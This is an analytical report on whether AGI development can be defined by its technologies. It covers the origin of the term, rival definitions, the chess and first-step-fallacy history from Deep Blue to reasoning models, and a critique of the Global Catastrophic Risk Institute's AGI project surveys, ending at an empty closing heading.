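# Defining AGI development by its technologies, and classifying the systems in between

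## What AGI is, and what it means for a technology to lead to it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most or all of the cognitive tasks people can do. It is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which can do only one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or filtering spam. No definition of AGI is generally accepted, and those in use differ on how well a system must perform and over how wide a range of tasks. Several large companies nonetheless name AGI as their goal, and governments have begun to use the term in strategies and policies. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Pei Wang calls it "simply impossible" to write a regulation that fits all the definitions.

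Much existing AI doesn't fit comfortably under either "narrow AI" or "AGI". An intermediate system is an existing system that someone places, or refuses to place, between the two. People who have to decide about such a system, or about the method behind it, tend to ask whether it "leads to AGI". It would be convenient if an engineer could look at how a system works and tell whether building it was AGI development. Whether that is possible depends on what AGI is and what "leads to" means.

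This report uses three technical terms throughout. Deep learning is a way of making software in which a computer adjusts the numbers in a many-layered network of simple units until the network gives good outputs for a large set of examples. A large language model (LLM) is such a network that engineers train first to predict what comes next in very large amounts of text, and then to follow instructions, reason and act. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems.

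### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. He wrote it for a conference that METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, dates to November 1997. Gubrud feared an arms race between countries with fully automated weapons factories, and thought AGI was one of two technologies that could cause it. He defined AGI as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and are usable "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind, such as running a mine, piloting an aeroplane or planning a battle. The systems did not have to copy the brain or be conscious.

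Hardly anyone noticed, and a group of AI researchers came up with the name again a few years later. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that in "2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book, provisionally titled "Real AI", on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. He thought the title was too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too, as he told the research institute MIRI in the interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence".

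The inventor Ray Kurzweil already used the term "strong AI" for much the same thing. Goertzel gives two reasons for not using it. It implied that other programs were "weak", which seemed needlessly insulting to the makers of a program like Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" in a debate, associated with John Searle, about whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. The editors learned of Gubrud's paper only afterwards.

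Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that the new name was a reaction to projects like Deep Blue by researchers who felt their colleagues had lost sight of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative. In her view, it arbitrarily divided computer scientists into those explicitly trying to build a machine that could do everything people do and those whose aims were more limited and therefore considered frivolous. If she is right, people were using the term to classify research by its stated purpose years before there was any system whose status as AGI was worth debating.

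### Three definitions in use now

OpenAI's charter, which METR dates to April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is an economic test of whether a system can do people's jobs better than they can.

A team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety drew on psychology instead. According to Fortune (2026), they followed a model of human cognition developed by the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, splitting general intelligence into ten cognitive domains and scoring AI systems across them. The best system they tested, OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025), scored 57%.

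François Chollet, an AI researcher who devised a well-known series of puzzle benchmarks, defines intelligence in terms of learning. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the disputes over the term "AGI", summarises his view that intelligence is the ability to learn efficiently something that nobody has taught you, and that a bigger model with more data is not automatically more intelligent.

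A single system could do well by one of these definitions and badly by another. A program that had absorbed every professional handbook might take over much paid work and still be hopeless at an unfamiliar puzzle. A fast learner with no knowledge of law or accounting could handle the puzzle but not work that depends on that knowledge. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, but by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

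Part of the confusion comes from not distinguishing how general a system is from how well it performs. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google pointed out to Musser that the first LLMs were general even though they were barely articulate. Goertzel had drawn the same distinction earlier and added that no real system will ever be totally general, though some are more general than others.

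Huxiu concludes that AGI is a standard people have to agree on, not a fact somebody could discover. That seems right about the word. But once people agree on a definition and a test, whether a given system passes is a question of fact, and so is whether a given technology led to that result.

### Endpoint and route

All these definitions describe the finished system. Applying them to development gives a definition by endpoint, in which AGI development is work that aims at or produces such a system, whatever the method. Gubrud explicitly left the method open. Meredith Ringel Morris of Google DeepMind, lead author of a 2023 proposal for grading AI systems, told Scientific American that her team also looked at what a system can do and set aside how it does it.

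An endpoint definition doesn't require anyone to predict which technique will lead to AGI, but it is hard to apply while the work is still going on. Until an AGI exists, an observer has to rely on what the builders say they are working toward, and builders may have reasons to claim more than they believe (to raise money, for example) or less (to avoid a regulator's attention).

A definition by route identifies AGI development by the kind of technology its builders use. For example, it might define AGI development as training very large neural networks on text, or as building software modeled on the human mind. An inspector could then classify a project by examining it, without guessing at anyone's intentions or waiting for the result.

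The line between the two sorts of definition is a little blurred, because some accounts of what AGI is also depend on how a system acquired its abilities. Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet. By that standard, two systems could have identical abilities and only one count as truly intelligent, because the other needed to read far more to acquire them. Chollet's emphasis on efficient learning has a similar implication.

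### Four meanings of "leads to AGI"

The claim that a technology leads to AGI could mean at least four things. The names for them below are working labels, not established terms.

- *Aim*: the builders intend their work to end in AGI. In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it was training a new model on the "path to AGI", which is a statement about where the company wanted to go.
- *Kind*: the method is the sort that AGI will use. Agüera y Arcas holds something like this about LLMs. Predicting the next word is a single task, he grants, but it demands so much knowledge of the world that a system which masters it gains a much broader capacity.
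- *Contribution*: AGI would come later without it. Bryson observes that work on supposedly narrow goals, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped to advance machine intelligence.
- *Degree*: the system already has part of what AGI has. When Microsoft researchers wrote in 2023 that OpenAI's model GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI, they were making a claim of this sort.

Any one of the four can be present without the others. In the early 1980s, Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project set ten-year goals such as holding a casual conversation, and never met them. Its aim is no evidence either way about whether its methods were the right kind. Degree doesn't establish kind either, because a system may have acquired some of the abilities of an AGI by a method that will stall well before it delivers the rest.

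Contribution on its own covers far too much, though it can look like the most objective of the four because it concerns causes and not intentions or resemblances. For example, engineers designed graphics chips to draw video games, which means doing the same small calculation for many points on a screen at once. Training a neural network also consists largely of simple arithmetic that can be done in parallel, and it became much faster when researchers moved it onto graphics chips. If AGI arrives through deep learning, it will very probably have arrived sooner because people wanted better-looking games. Yet it would be absurd to say that someone who designed a games chip in the 1990s was engaged in AGI development. If she was, it is hard to see why the same wouldn't be true of the gamers who bought the chips, the power companies, or everyone whose web posts were used to train an LLM.

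Counting only large contributions does not repair the test, because the contribution of graphics chips was large. Requiring that contributors knew what their work was for would exclude the games designers and include an engineer who designs a chip today for an AI company's data centre. That seems right, but the test would then depend on people's aims. Requiring that the contribution be a method of producing intelligent behaviour, and not just a helpful input, would make the test depend on the kind of contribution. Contribution may well be necessary for "leads to AGI" in some uses of the phrase, but it is not enough in any use meant to separate AGI development from the rest of the economy.

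### Who writes the list?

Defining AGI development by its technologies requires a list of those technologies. Whoever writes the list must first decide what AGI is and which technologies will lead to it. The first decision affects the list because the technology that best replaces office workers may not be the one that best learns an unfamiliar game. The second is the main difficulty with this approach, because the list was supposed to identify what leads to AGI.

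Such a list can therefore be a stipulation, a forecast or a judgement in hindsight. A legislature can stipulate that, for the purposes of some law, AGI development means work with certain technologies. That stipulation cannot be false, but it can be useless if AGI comes from other technologies or if the list includes a lot of harmless software. A forecast may turn out to be wrong, and people who disagree about the future of AI will disagree about the list. Hindsight is the most dependable basis, but it comes too late for decisions about what to fund or restrict, because historians can trace which technologies led to AGI only after it exists.

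It may seem that this proves too much, because people do define other kinds of development by their technologies. Governments treat the enrichment of uranium as a possible step towards a bomb, and nobody complains of circularity. But bombs exist, and physicists know how they work and what they require. (Even there, enriched uranium also fuels power stations, so that inspectors end up asking about aims.)

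A closer comparison is nanotechnology, the main subject of Gubrud's paper. He was writing about assemblers, hypothetical machines that would build things molecule by molecule and could copy themselves. *Nanotechnology and International Security* names nanoelectronics, nanofabrication, biotechnology and supramolecular chemistry as steps towards them. This defined the development of something that did not exist by the technologies expected to lead to it, so the definition was also a forecast. Biotechnology has since become an enormous industry for other reasons, and few people in it would say they are developing assemblers. Gubrud was more cautious about AI. He expected it to "evolve through varied and unexpected forms" and did not list comparable steps towards it.

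### Technological trajectories

The concept of a technological paradigm offers a more careful way to talk about where a technology is going. In 1982 the economist Giovanni Dosi adapted Thomas Kuhn's idea that scientists in a mature field share a paradigm, arguing that engineers do too. *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development* (Cimoli and Dosi, 1995) sets the idea out in more detail. A technological paradigm includes the knowledge that an activity rests on, some of it unwritten. It also includes practitioners' shared view of "how to do things" and how to improve them, and usually a basic model of the product that they keep modifying.

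A technological trajectory is the path of improvement that results. One can measure it by tracking a few central characteristics of the product over time, such as an aircraft's speed, range, take-off weight and the load on its wings. *Technology and the Economy* (Dosi, Orsenigo and Sylos Labini, 2002) gives Moore's law as the most famous case, the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip and in microprocessor speed.

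The theory makes testable claims. Cimoli and Dosi expect the direction of improvement to stay fairly steady even when prices and market conditions change, and to shift mainly when the underlying knowledge changes radically. They also think that problems created by earlier technical changes partly drive later ones. For example, a faster machine tool needs tougher cutting materials, which in turn force changes in other parts of the machine.

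LLMs seem to fit this description reasonably well. Their makers share a basic model, follow progress on benchmarks, and have a common view of how to improve the model, which for some years was mostly to use more data, more computation and bigger networks. So a trajectory is a firmer basis for "kind" than resemblance. Two systems belong to the same line of development if engineers get from one to the other through improvements that follow from their shared paradigm, and an outsider can check whether they did.

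We can't tell from a technology's trajectory where it will end. No one could have predicted from decades of steady gains in the speed and range of propeller aircraft whether propellers would ever break the sound barrier, and engineers who wanted to fly much faster turned to the jet engine, which relied on different knowledge. Dosi did not claim he could foresee such changes. STEPS Centre's *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, a short summary of his 1982 article, notes that he could offer no model to predict which paradigm would emerge, and that he conceded that his analogy between science and technology might be tenuous. We can test now whether LLMs are on a trajectory, but the claim that it ends in AGI is still a forecast.

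The theory also gives a reason to be wary when experts in a technology make that forecast. Cimoli and Dosi call learning within a paradigm "local", because engineers mostly explore techniques close to the ones they already use. Experts are therefore well placed to predict what the next version of their technology will do, but they may be no better than anyone else at noticing that a different technology leads to AGI.

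## Chess programs and the claim that every advance is a first step

Some founders of AI thought that a machine that could play good chess would be most of the way to general intelligence. Computers now beat every human player, and their methods are public, so chess is a good test of the simple rule that AI comes a step closer to AGI whenever a machine does something that used to take human intelligence. Under this rule, progress is a matter of degree alone, judged by what a machine can do regardless of how it does it.

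### Why chess

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon gave four reasons for starting with chess: the moves and the goal are sharply defined, the problem is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult, the game's discrete structure suits a digital computer, and people generally believe that playing well requires thinking. He argued that a machine that played well would therefore force people either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by thinking. Only the fourth reason concerns intelligence in general. The other three make chess convenient for a computer, which is also a reason to doubt that success at it would carry over to less clearly defined tasks.

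Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote an early chess program called NSS, argued in 1958 that chess was the intellectual game above all others, and that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. NSS proposed only a few moves that served goals such as protecting the king or controlling the centre, roughly as a human player might.

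They reasoned that people need general abilities such as planning and judgement to play chess well, so a machine that plays well will have them too. That follows only if it is impossible to play well without those abilities. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's page *Herbert Simon*, Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, and the computer that succeeded worked quite differently from NSS.

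### How Deep Blue chose its moves

Feng-hsiung Hsu began the project that became Deep Blue at Carnegie Mellon University in 1985 and continued it at IBM. In May 1997, Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match.

Deep Blue chose its moves by tree search. It generated the legal moves from the current position, then the opponent's replies, then its own replies to those, and so on. It scored the position at the end of each line and worked backwards, assuming that each side would always choose its best move.

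The difficulty is the number of positions. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking 12 moves ahead (six by each side) would mean scoring about 35¹² final positions, or 3.4 billion billion. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second on average and would have needed more than 500 years to finish the search.

Alpha–beta pruning, a technique from the 1950s, removes most of this work without changing the result. Suppose the program has established that one move keeps the game level. It then looks at a second move and finds that the opponent can win a rook in reply. It can drop the second move at once, because the opponent's other replies could only make that move worse. If the program tries the best moves first, it needs to score only about 2 × 35⁶ final positions, or 3.7 billion, which takes 18 seconds at Deep Blue's speed. No program orders its moves perfectly,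 so the search takes longer in practice, but tournament players have around three minutes per move.

Deep Blue scored positions with an evaluation function, a formula that adds up points for features such as extra pieces, an exposed king or a rook with a clear file. The 1997 version had over 8,000 features. The team took many of them from chess knowledge and set their values largely by hand, with advice from the grandmaster Joel Benjamin.

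Deep Blue's speed came from special hardware. The IBM supercomputer had 480 custom chips that could generate and score chess positions, and these provided most of its computing power (Hsu, 1999, *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*). When Hsu designed Deep Blue's predecessor, one of his original goals was to see what would happen if he made an existing type of chess machine about a thousand times faster. Nothing in the design required the machine to do anything except play chess.

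### The first-step fallacy

IBM's victory nevertheless led people to announce a first step towards something much larger. A logician, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, had objected to announcements of this kind in the 1960s. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, credits him with the name "first step fallacy" in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012). Written out, the reasoning they attack goes roughly like this:

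1. A machine has done something that takes intelligence when people do it.
2. All such achievements lie on one continuum, with general intelligence at the far end.
3. So this machine is closer to general intelligence than earlier machines were.
4. So researchers who go on improving such machines will eventually get there.

Dreyfus objects that anyone who calls an achievement a first step has already assumed that a successful last step exists. He remarks that climbing a hill doesn't assure anyone of reaching the sky by continuing. The climber really is a little closer to the sky, so the example counts against the move from (3) to (4) even if we grant everything before it.

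Dreyfus also claims that there is no reason to think AI is possible at all, in which case talk of incremental progress towards it makes no sense. That claim needs a separate argument. Bar-Hillel argues only that early success can't establish later success, and someone who is confident that AGI is possible can accept this.

Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) lists four fallacies, the first of which is the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a report on a workshop where she presented the idea, describes it as the belief that progress in one domain is ultimately progress towards AI that works across domains. Her examples are Deep Blue, which was hailed as "the first step of an AI revolution"; Watson, IBM's question-answering system, which the company described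 in similar terms; and GPT-3, a large language model OpenAI released in 2020.

Mitchell quotes Dreyfus's description of researchers who believe they have been "inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI", so that even trivial improvements count as progress. She also quotes his brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Both Mitchell and Hubert Dreyfus see common sense, the everyday knowledge that people use without noticing it, as the obstacle hidden by the supposed continuum.

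The monkey in the tree is closer to the moon than it was on the ground, so it has made progress in degree. But climbing is the wrong kind of method, because no tree is tall enough and rockets don't work by climbing. A contribution is as easy to claim here as it was for graphics chips, since many biologists think primates evolved grasping hands because they lived in trees, and people used their hands to build rockets.

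Still, an argument that commits the fallacy can have a true conclusion, so citing the monkey doesn't show that a new system leads nowhere. To find that out, we have to look at what later builders did with the system.

### What later builders reused

Suppose we count an advance as a step towards a later system if that system's builders reused the method. Contributions of money, publicity or useful hardware then don't count.

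Deep Blue does poorly on this test. Its chips and 8,000 features had no use outside chess. Alpha–beta pruning is more general and is still used in strong chess programs, but it was four decades old by 1997. It also works less well in games with many more moves to consider. A typical Go position has around 250 legal moves, and nobody managed to write a good evaluation function for the game by hand. For years after Kasparov's defeat, the best Go programs lost to strong amateurs.

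Later researchers arguably did take one lesson from Deep Blue. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), used computer chess as a leading example in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge. People who train LLMs often cite the essay. But this is a lesson about how to do research, not a technique, and Deep Blue is a mixed example of it because its evaluation function contained so much hand-coded chess knowledge.

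### Learning from self-play

A different line of game programs, which learned by playing against themselves, had started before Deep Blue. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, also at IBM, wrote a draughts program that adjusted its own evaluation function in this way. Gerald Tesauro, another IBM researcher, did the same for backgammon with a neural network in the early 1990s.

Tesauro's program, TD-Gammon, estimated each side's chance of winning from the current position. Suppose it gave itself a 60% chance, and one move later the estimate was 70%. The training procedure then nudged the network so that it would rate the earlier position slightly higher next time. At the end of a game, the actual result took the place of the next estimate. In symbols, with V for the estimate and α for a small number that sets the size of the nudge, the value of the position at time t moves by

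α × (V at time t+1 − V at time t).

As this is repeated over many games, information about who won reaches earlier and earlier positions. One version of TD-Gammon learned from about 1.5 million games against itself and played close to the level of the best humans, with help from some features Tesauro designed.

DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. Its designers first trained a "policy network" to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions. The network then played against versions of itself, and training made moves from won games more likely and those from lost games less likely. A second network learned to estimate who would win from a given position. During a match, AlphaGo used both networks to focus its tree search on promising moves.

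AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor from 2017, dropped the human games. It started with only the rules and used the same procedure for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, although it trained a separate network for each. A single network gave both a probability p for each move and a prediction v of the final result. A tree search guided by the network usually produced better choices than the network alone, so the search could act as its teacher. After each game, training reduced the quantity

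(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a term that kept the network's numbers small. Here z is the actual result and π is the share of the search that went to each move. Making the left-hand part smaller improves the prediction of who will win, and making the rest smaller brings the network's preferences closer to those of the search. The improved network then guides a better search, and the cycle repeats.

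AlphaZero examined roughly 60,000 chess positions per second, over 3,000 times fewer than Deep Blue, yet was far stronger. It had learned which moves were worth examining, knowledge that Newell, Shaw and Simon had hoped to write into NSS by hand.

Parts of this reappear in reasoning models, which are LLMs that write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. Most companies reveal little about how they train these models, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a fairly detailed account of its model R1. An experimental version, R1-Zero, made several attempts at each of a set of mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program could check. Training then made the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. This closely resembles how AlphaGo's policy network learned from won and lost games.

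Like AlphaZero, R1-Zero was trained by reinforcement learning from results that a computer can check. But it had no opponent, so there was no self-play in the ordinary sense, and it began from a network already trained on a great deal of human text. The DeepSeek team also tried a tree search inspired by AlphaGo and AlphaZero, without success. A text can be continued in vastly more ways than a board game, and the team found it hard to train a network that could judge unfinished reasoning well enough to guide the search.

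TD-Gammon and Deep Blue were narrow programs from the same company in the same decade, but they led to very different later systems. Deep Blue was much more famous, and anyone judging by the prestige of the game would have called it the bigger step. Comparing their methods might not have helped much at the time. Early attempts to repeat TD-Gammon's success in chess and Go did less well, and many researchers concluded that its approach suited only backgammon, where the dice force the program to explore a wide range of positions. The reuse test therefore needs hindsight. It also shows only that self-play programs were a step towards reasoning models. Whether LLMs are a route to AGI is a separate dispute.

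### GPT-3 and few-shot learning

GPT-3 is the system that fits least well on Mitchell's list. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that denying GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence seemed misguided, given the importance of few-shot learning. The reader granted that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited training data, such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks with little.

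Few-shot learning means learning a task from a few examples. A user could give GPT-3 three English words with their French translations, add a fourth English word, and get the French for it. The user could then do the same with film reviews and star ratings. The network's internal numbers stayed the same throughout, and no engineer had to train it for either task. Deep Blue could not have learned to play draughts from a few example moves.

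This is a good reply because it points to a mechanism for taking on new tasks, which is close to what "general" means and matters for definitions like Chollet's that put learning first. The reply doesn't rely on GPT-3 being impressive at any one thing, and GPT-3 was often unreliable. The mechanism also passes the reuse test, since people still routinely put examples and instructions into a prompt to get an LLM to do something new. Mitchell was writing in 2021, when it was much less clear what the mechanism would lead to.

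The reply doesn't answer all of her objection. An LLM that picks up a task from three examples may be relying on thousands of similar tasks in its training data, and if so, it could fail on a task unlike any of them. This possibility counts against the claim that GPT-3's method will get all the way to AGI, but it is a weak reason for putting GPT-3 in the same class as Deep Blue.

### Is there a line to advance along?

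*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), argues that no single scale ranks every intelligent being. Building on a critique by the philosopher Susan Schneider, it rejects what it calls the linear model, which places narrow AI below humans, AGI at about the human level and superintelligence above. That model makes it sound natural to call an advance a "first step".

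They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. A system can do very well with some combinations of goal and environment and fail with others. To rank systems, someone would have to list all the types of task, weight each one by importance and combine the results into a score. Any such formula would be arbitrary, since one might give a system a score of 3.56 and another, equally plausible, might give it a very different score.

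Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be "strange intelligence", a mixture of superhuman abilities and failures that few humans would share. For instance, image classifiers recognise objects under a huge range of conditions but can fail when a picture is changed in ways no human would notice. They think such errors don't by themselves show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as being fooled by optical illusions doesn't show that people lack it. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine has the broad abilities that may go with such a score in humans.

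Their view is consistent with Mitchell's, although the two seem to conflict. She denies that narrow and general intelligence form a continuum, while they say that there is no sharp break between narrow and general intelligence and that every intelligence is narrow in some ways. But they accept degrees of generality only in a space with a great many dimensions, and Mitchell objects to the idea that improvement at any task is movement towards the same place.

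On Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument, which of two systems is "closer to AGI" depends on how we weight different tasks, unless one system is at least as good as the other at every task and better at some. Successive versions of the same product sometimes come close to meeting that condition. Deep Blue and GPT-3 don't, because Deep Blue was far better at chess and GPT-3 at nearly everything else. The argument is also weaker where abilities rise and fall together. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that a single scale loses information to the extent that the correlations are weak, and LLMs' scores on many different benchmarks tend to improve together. One number may therefore summarise progress among LLMs quite well but be of little use for comparing an LLM with a chess computer.

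We can still speak of a path to AGI despite this objection, but only if we define the path by methods. AlphaZero could play three board games, which makes it almost as narrow as Deep Blue on any sensible weighting of human tasks. Classifying systems by their abilities would therefore group the two together. It would also hide an important difference, which is that people who train reasoning models use a relative of AlphaZero's learning method but have no use for Deep Blue's evaluation function.

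## The surveys of AGI projects and the rule they used

We can tell only in hindsight which methods later builders reused, so this doesn't help someone who wants to know who is working on AGI now. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American think tank, has twice tried to list every active AGI project in the world. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 projects, and *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72. The researchers chose which projects to include mostly by what the builders said they were trying to make.

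Earlier surveys had compared the technical designs of selected projects. The institute was interested in policy, so it wanted to know which countries the projects were in, what their builders wanted from AGI and whether they took its dangers seriously. An incomplete or inaccurate list of projects would make the answers unreliable.

### From 45 projects to 72

Most of the increase from 45 projects in 30 countries to 72 in 37 came from better searching. Of the 45 projects on the first list, 33 were still active in 2020. The second list added 39 more, but 24 of these had already been running in 2017 and Baum had missed them. Counting those 24, and one more that had since stopped, at least 70 projects were active in 2017, compared with 72 in 2020.

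Fitzgerald and colleagues also found 26 of the 39 newcomers through sources that Baum had not used. With his methods they would have listed 46 projects, one more than he did.

The number of countries is also a little misleading, because it includes places where a project only had a partner or a second office. People in 23 countries led the 72 projects, 32 of which were based in the United States. One European consortium, the Human Brain Project, was present in 19 countries.

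### How they searched and sorted

Fitzgerald and colleagues did most of their research between June and September 2020. They started from the 2017 list, suggestions from its readers and their own knowledge. They ran keyword searches on Google, Google Scholar, LinkedIn, Crunchbase (a database of companies) and GitHub (a site where programmers share code). They also went through eleven older surveys, as well as all issues of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* and proceedings of the AGI conference published since the 2017 list. They searched only in English.

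A project counted as active if it had shown some public sign of activity between 2018 and 2020, such as a paper, a blog post or a change to its website. The sign didn't have to show progress, since the real work might be private. A project that had closed in 2019 still counted, so the 2020 list included Brain2Bot, a company whose founder ran it from 2015 to 2019.

They then put each candidate into one of five groups:

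1. Active AGI projects (72).
2. AGI projects that had stopped since 2017 and about which there was something new to record (5).
3. Other notable projects (69). These were mostly older projects that had stopped, work on hardware or safety, and narrow AI groups at large companies.
4. Projects that claimed to work on AGI but showed little sign of doing so (39).
5. Projects not worth including at all.

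To enter the first group, a project had to identify as AGI, or do research and development to build something "considered to be AGI, human-level intelligence, or superintelligence". The first condition concerns the project's aim, while the second leaves open whose judgment counts, and in practice the surveyors used their own. ACT-R, for example, is a theory of human cognition at Carnegie Mellon University, with software for simulating it, and its website describes it in purely academic terms. It was presumably included because it is a cognitive architecture, a model of how a whole mind is organised, and the study of such models overlaps with AGI research. The list also includes LIDA, whose predecessor assigned jobs to sailors in the US Navy.

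Fitzgerald and colleagues also write that everything on the list has the "potential to be AGI or contribute to the development of AGI". They did not apply this literally, and put Intel's brain-inspired Loihi chip in the third group. A literal reading would also include the makers of graphics chips.

The fourth group shows that a claim to be working on AGI was not enough. The surveyors detected no AGI in its projects, which include a program that plays draughts, several chatbots and a library for handling dates and times. They suspect that some of the developers used the term to attract attention, for instance from search engines. So in practice the surveyors required a stated aim and some visible work towards it, with exceptions for particular kinds of technology.

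### Two rulings on technology

A brain emulation is a computer copy of a biological brain. People sometimes treat emulation as an alternative to AGI, as Baum did in an earlier paper with a colleague. For the survey, he and his co-authors counted it as a type of AGI because an emulation would be a computational entity with general intelligence. This follows from an endpoint definition, since a working copy of a human brain should be able to do whatever the original could.

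Blue Brain, a project in Lausanne that set out to build a detailed simulation of a mouse brain, appears in the surveys as one of the four largest AGI projects in the world, together with the Human Brain Project, DeepMind and OpenAI. Yet the BRAIN Initiative in the United States and Brain/MINDS in Japan were placed in the third group, as basic neuroscience. A scientist could have worked at Blue Brain for years without any interest in AGI, so the surveys seem to have included the project because of the kind of work it did.

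For deep learning they did the reverse, excluding any project that worked only on deep learning and related techniques unless its members said explicitly that they were trying to build AGI. They gave three reasons: experts disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI, there were too many such projects to examine one by one, and including them all would have dominated the results and shown only that many people were working on deep learning.

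Only the first reason is about AGI. Leaving out a kind of project because it is so common makes a survey more interesting, but the survey then doesn't describe the field.

Selecting projects by their aims was defensible, because a list of everyone using deep learning would have included a vast number of companies that sort photographs or recommend films, making it useless for policy. The rule kept the list manageable and still included some of the people who were betting on deep learning. One of them was Real AI, a Hong Kong company on the 2017 list, which studied deep learning on the premise that it could scale up to AGI. OpenAI and DeepMind were also included.

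Still, applying both rulings in one survey is odd. A simulated mouse brain counted even if nobody involved mentioned AGI, while a neural network that could write essays counted only if its makers did. No definition of AGI implies this difference. Fitzgerald and colleagues warned in their conclusion that if AGI could come from deep learning, the field "would look substantially different from the picture painted in this paper".

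### The companies they left out

Fitzgerald and colleagues looked carefully at Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Intel, Salesforce, Sony and Twitter, but found no AGI projects at any of them. Salesforce was a close call because its chief scientist, Richard Socher, reportedly hoped to build AGI, but they saw no sign that the company's AI product, Einstein, was part of that plan.

They also left out Google Brain, then one of Google's two main AI laboratories, because it was not "sufficiently focused on AGI". They knew its researchers had worked with DeepMind on AGI, but judged that the group mostly did narrow AI.

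In retrospect, this omission matters most. In 2017 eight researchers, nearly all of them at Google Brain or its sister division Google Research, published *Attention Is All You Need*. The paper introduced the transformer, the network design behind almost every LLM since, and presented it mainly as a better way to translate between languages.

Leaving out Google Brain was defensible given its goals, because a translation system is not AGI and most of the group's work was similarly limited in aim. But it is hard to think of a worse omission from a list of contributors to later general-purpose systems, because Google Brain invented the transformer. OpenAI, which made the most of that method in its GPT models (the "T" stands for "transformer"), was on the list because it said it was building AGI. Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind in 2023.

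The survey also concluded that there had been "little change in the field of AGI R&D between 2017 and 2020". The transformer paper came out in 2017 and GPT-3 in 2020. The surveyors were tracking things like countries, institutions and goals, and said they were not assessing technical progress, so this conclusion was not exactly a mistake. But a policymaker who read only the summary could easily have thought that little had happened.

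### How the list has aged

According to Euronews (2025), a December 2025 safety assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, found that eight major AI companies lacked credible plans for preventing catastrophe as companies raced toward AGI. The eight were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai.

Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek did not exist in 2020. Of the other five, the 2020 list included OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta (then Facebook), though Meta was listed only for CommAI, a medium-sized project on general-purpose agents. The surveyors excluded Alibaba because they decided that its laboratories did only narrow AI. Z.ai, founded in Beijing in 2019 as Zhipu AI, is not among the 72 projects listed, perhaps because nobody searched in Chinese. Including three of the five is a fairly good result for a list based largely on what people said about themselves.

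The treatment of Alibaba may not have been an error at the time. A company can quickly adopt AGI as a goal, using the staff, computers and data it already has. Any list based on aims can therefore go out of date even if the engineers' work stays the same.

The list also includes many projects that few people would now call important. Thirty of the 72 had about five full-time staff or fewer, and some were one person's hobby. Drayker, in Brazil, seemed to have one public member. Astrum, in Canada, promised AGI within a decade, but its founder had since taken a job elsewhere. Even Baidu Research was listed because of a 2018 claim that no longer seemed to be a big part of its work.

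Whether it was wrong to include them depends on what the list was for. Someone with no staff can sincerely try to build AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues add that the first project to succeed might be a small, underfunded group that gets lucky, and they recorded each project's size so that readers could ignore the small ones. Filtering by size would not have excluded the Human Brain Project or Blue Brain, however. The Human Brain Project's ten years of funding ran out in 2023, and neither project had produced anything like a general AI.

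Companies' statements may be a poor guide to whether they want to build AGI, since companies seem to understate their interest in profit. Forty-five of the survey's 72 projects belonged to for-profit corporations, but only three listed profit as a goal, and the surveyors suspected that the real number was higher.

### Who draws the line?

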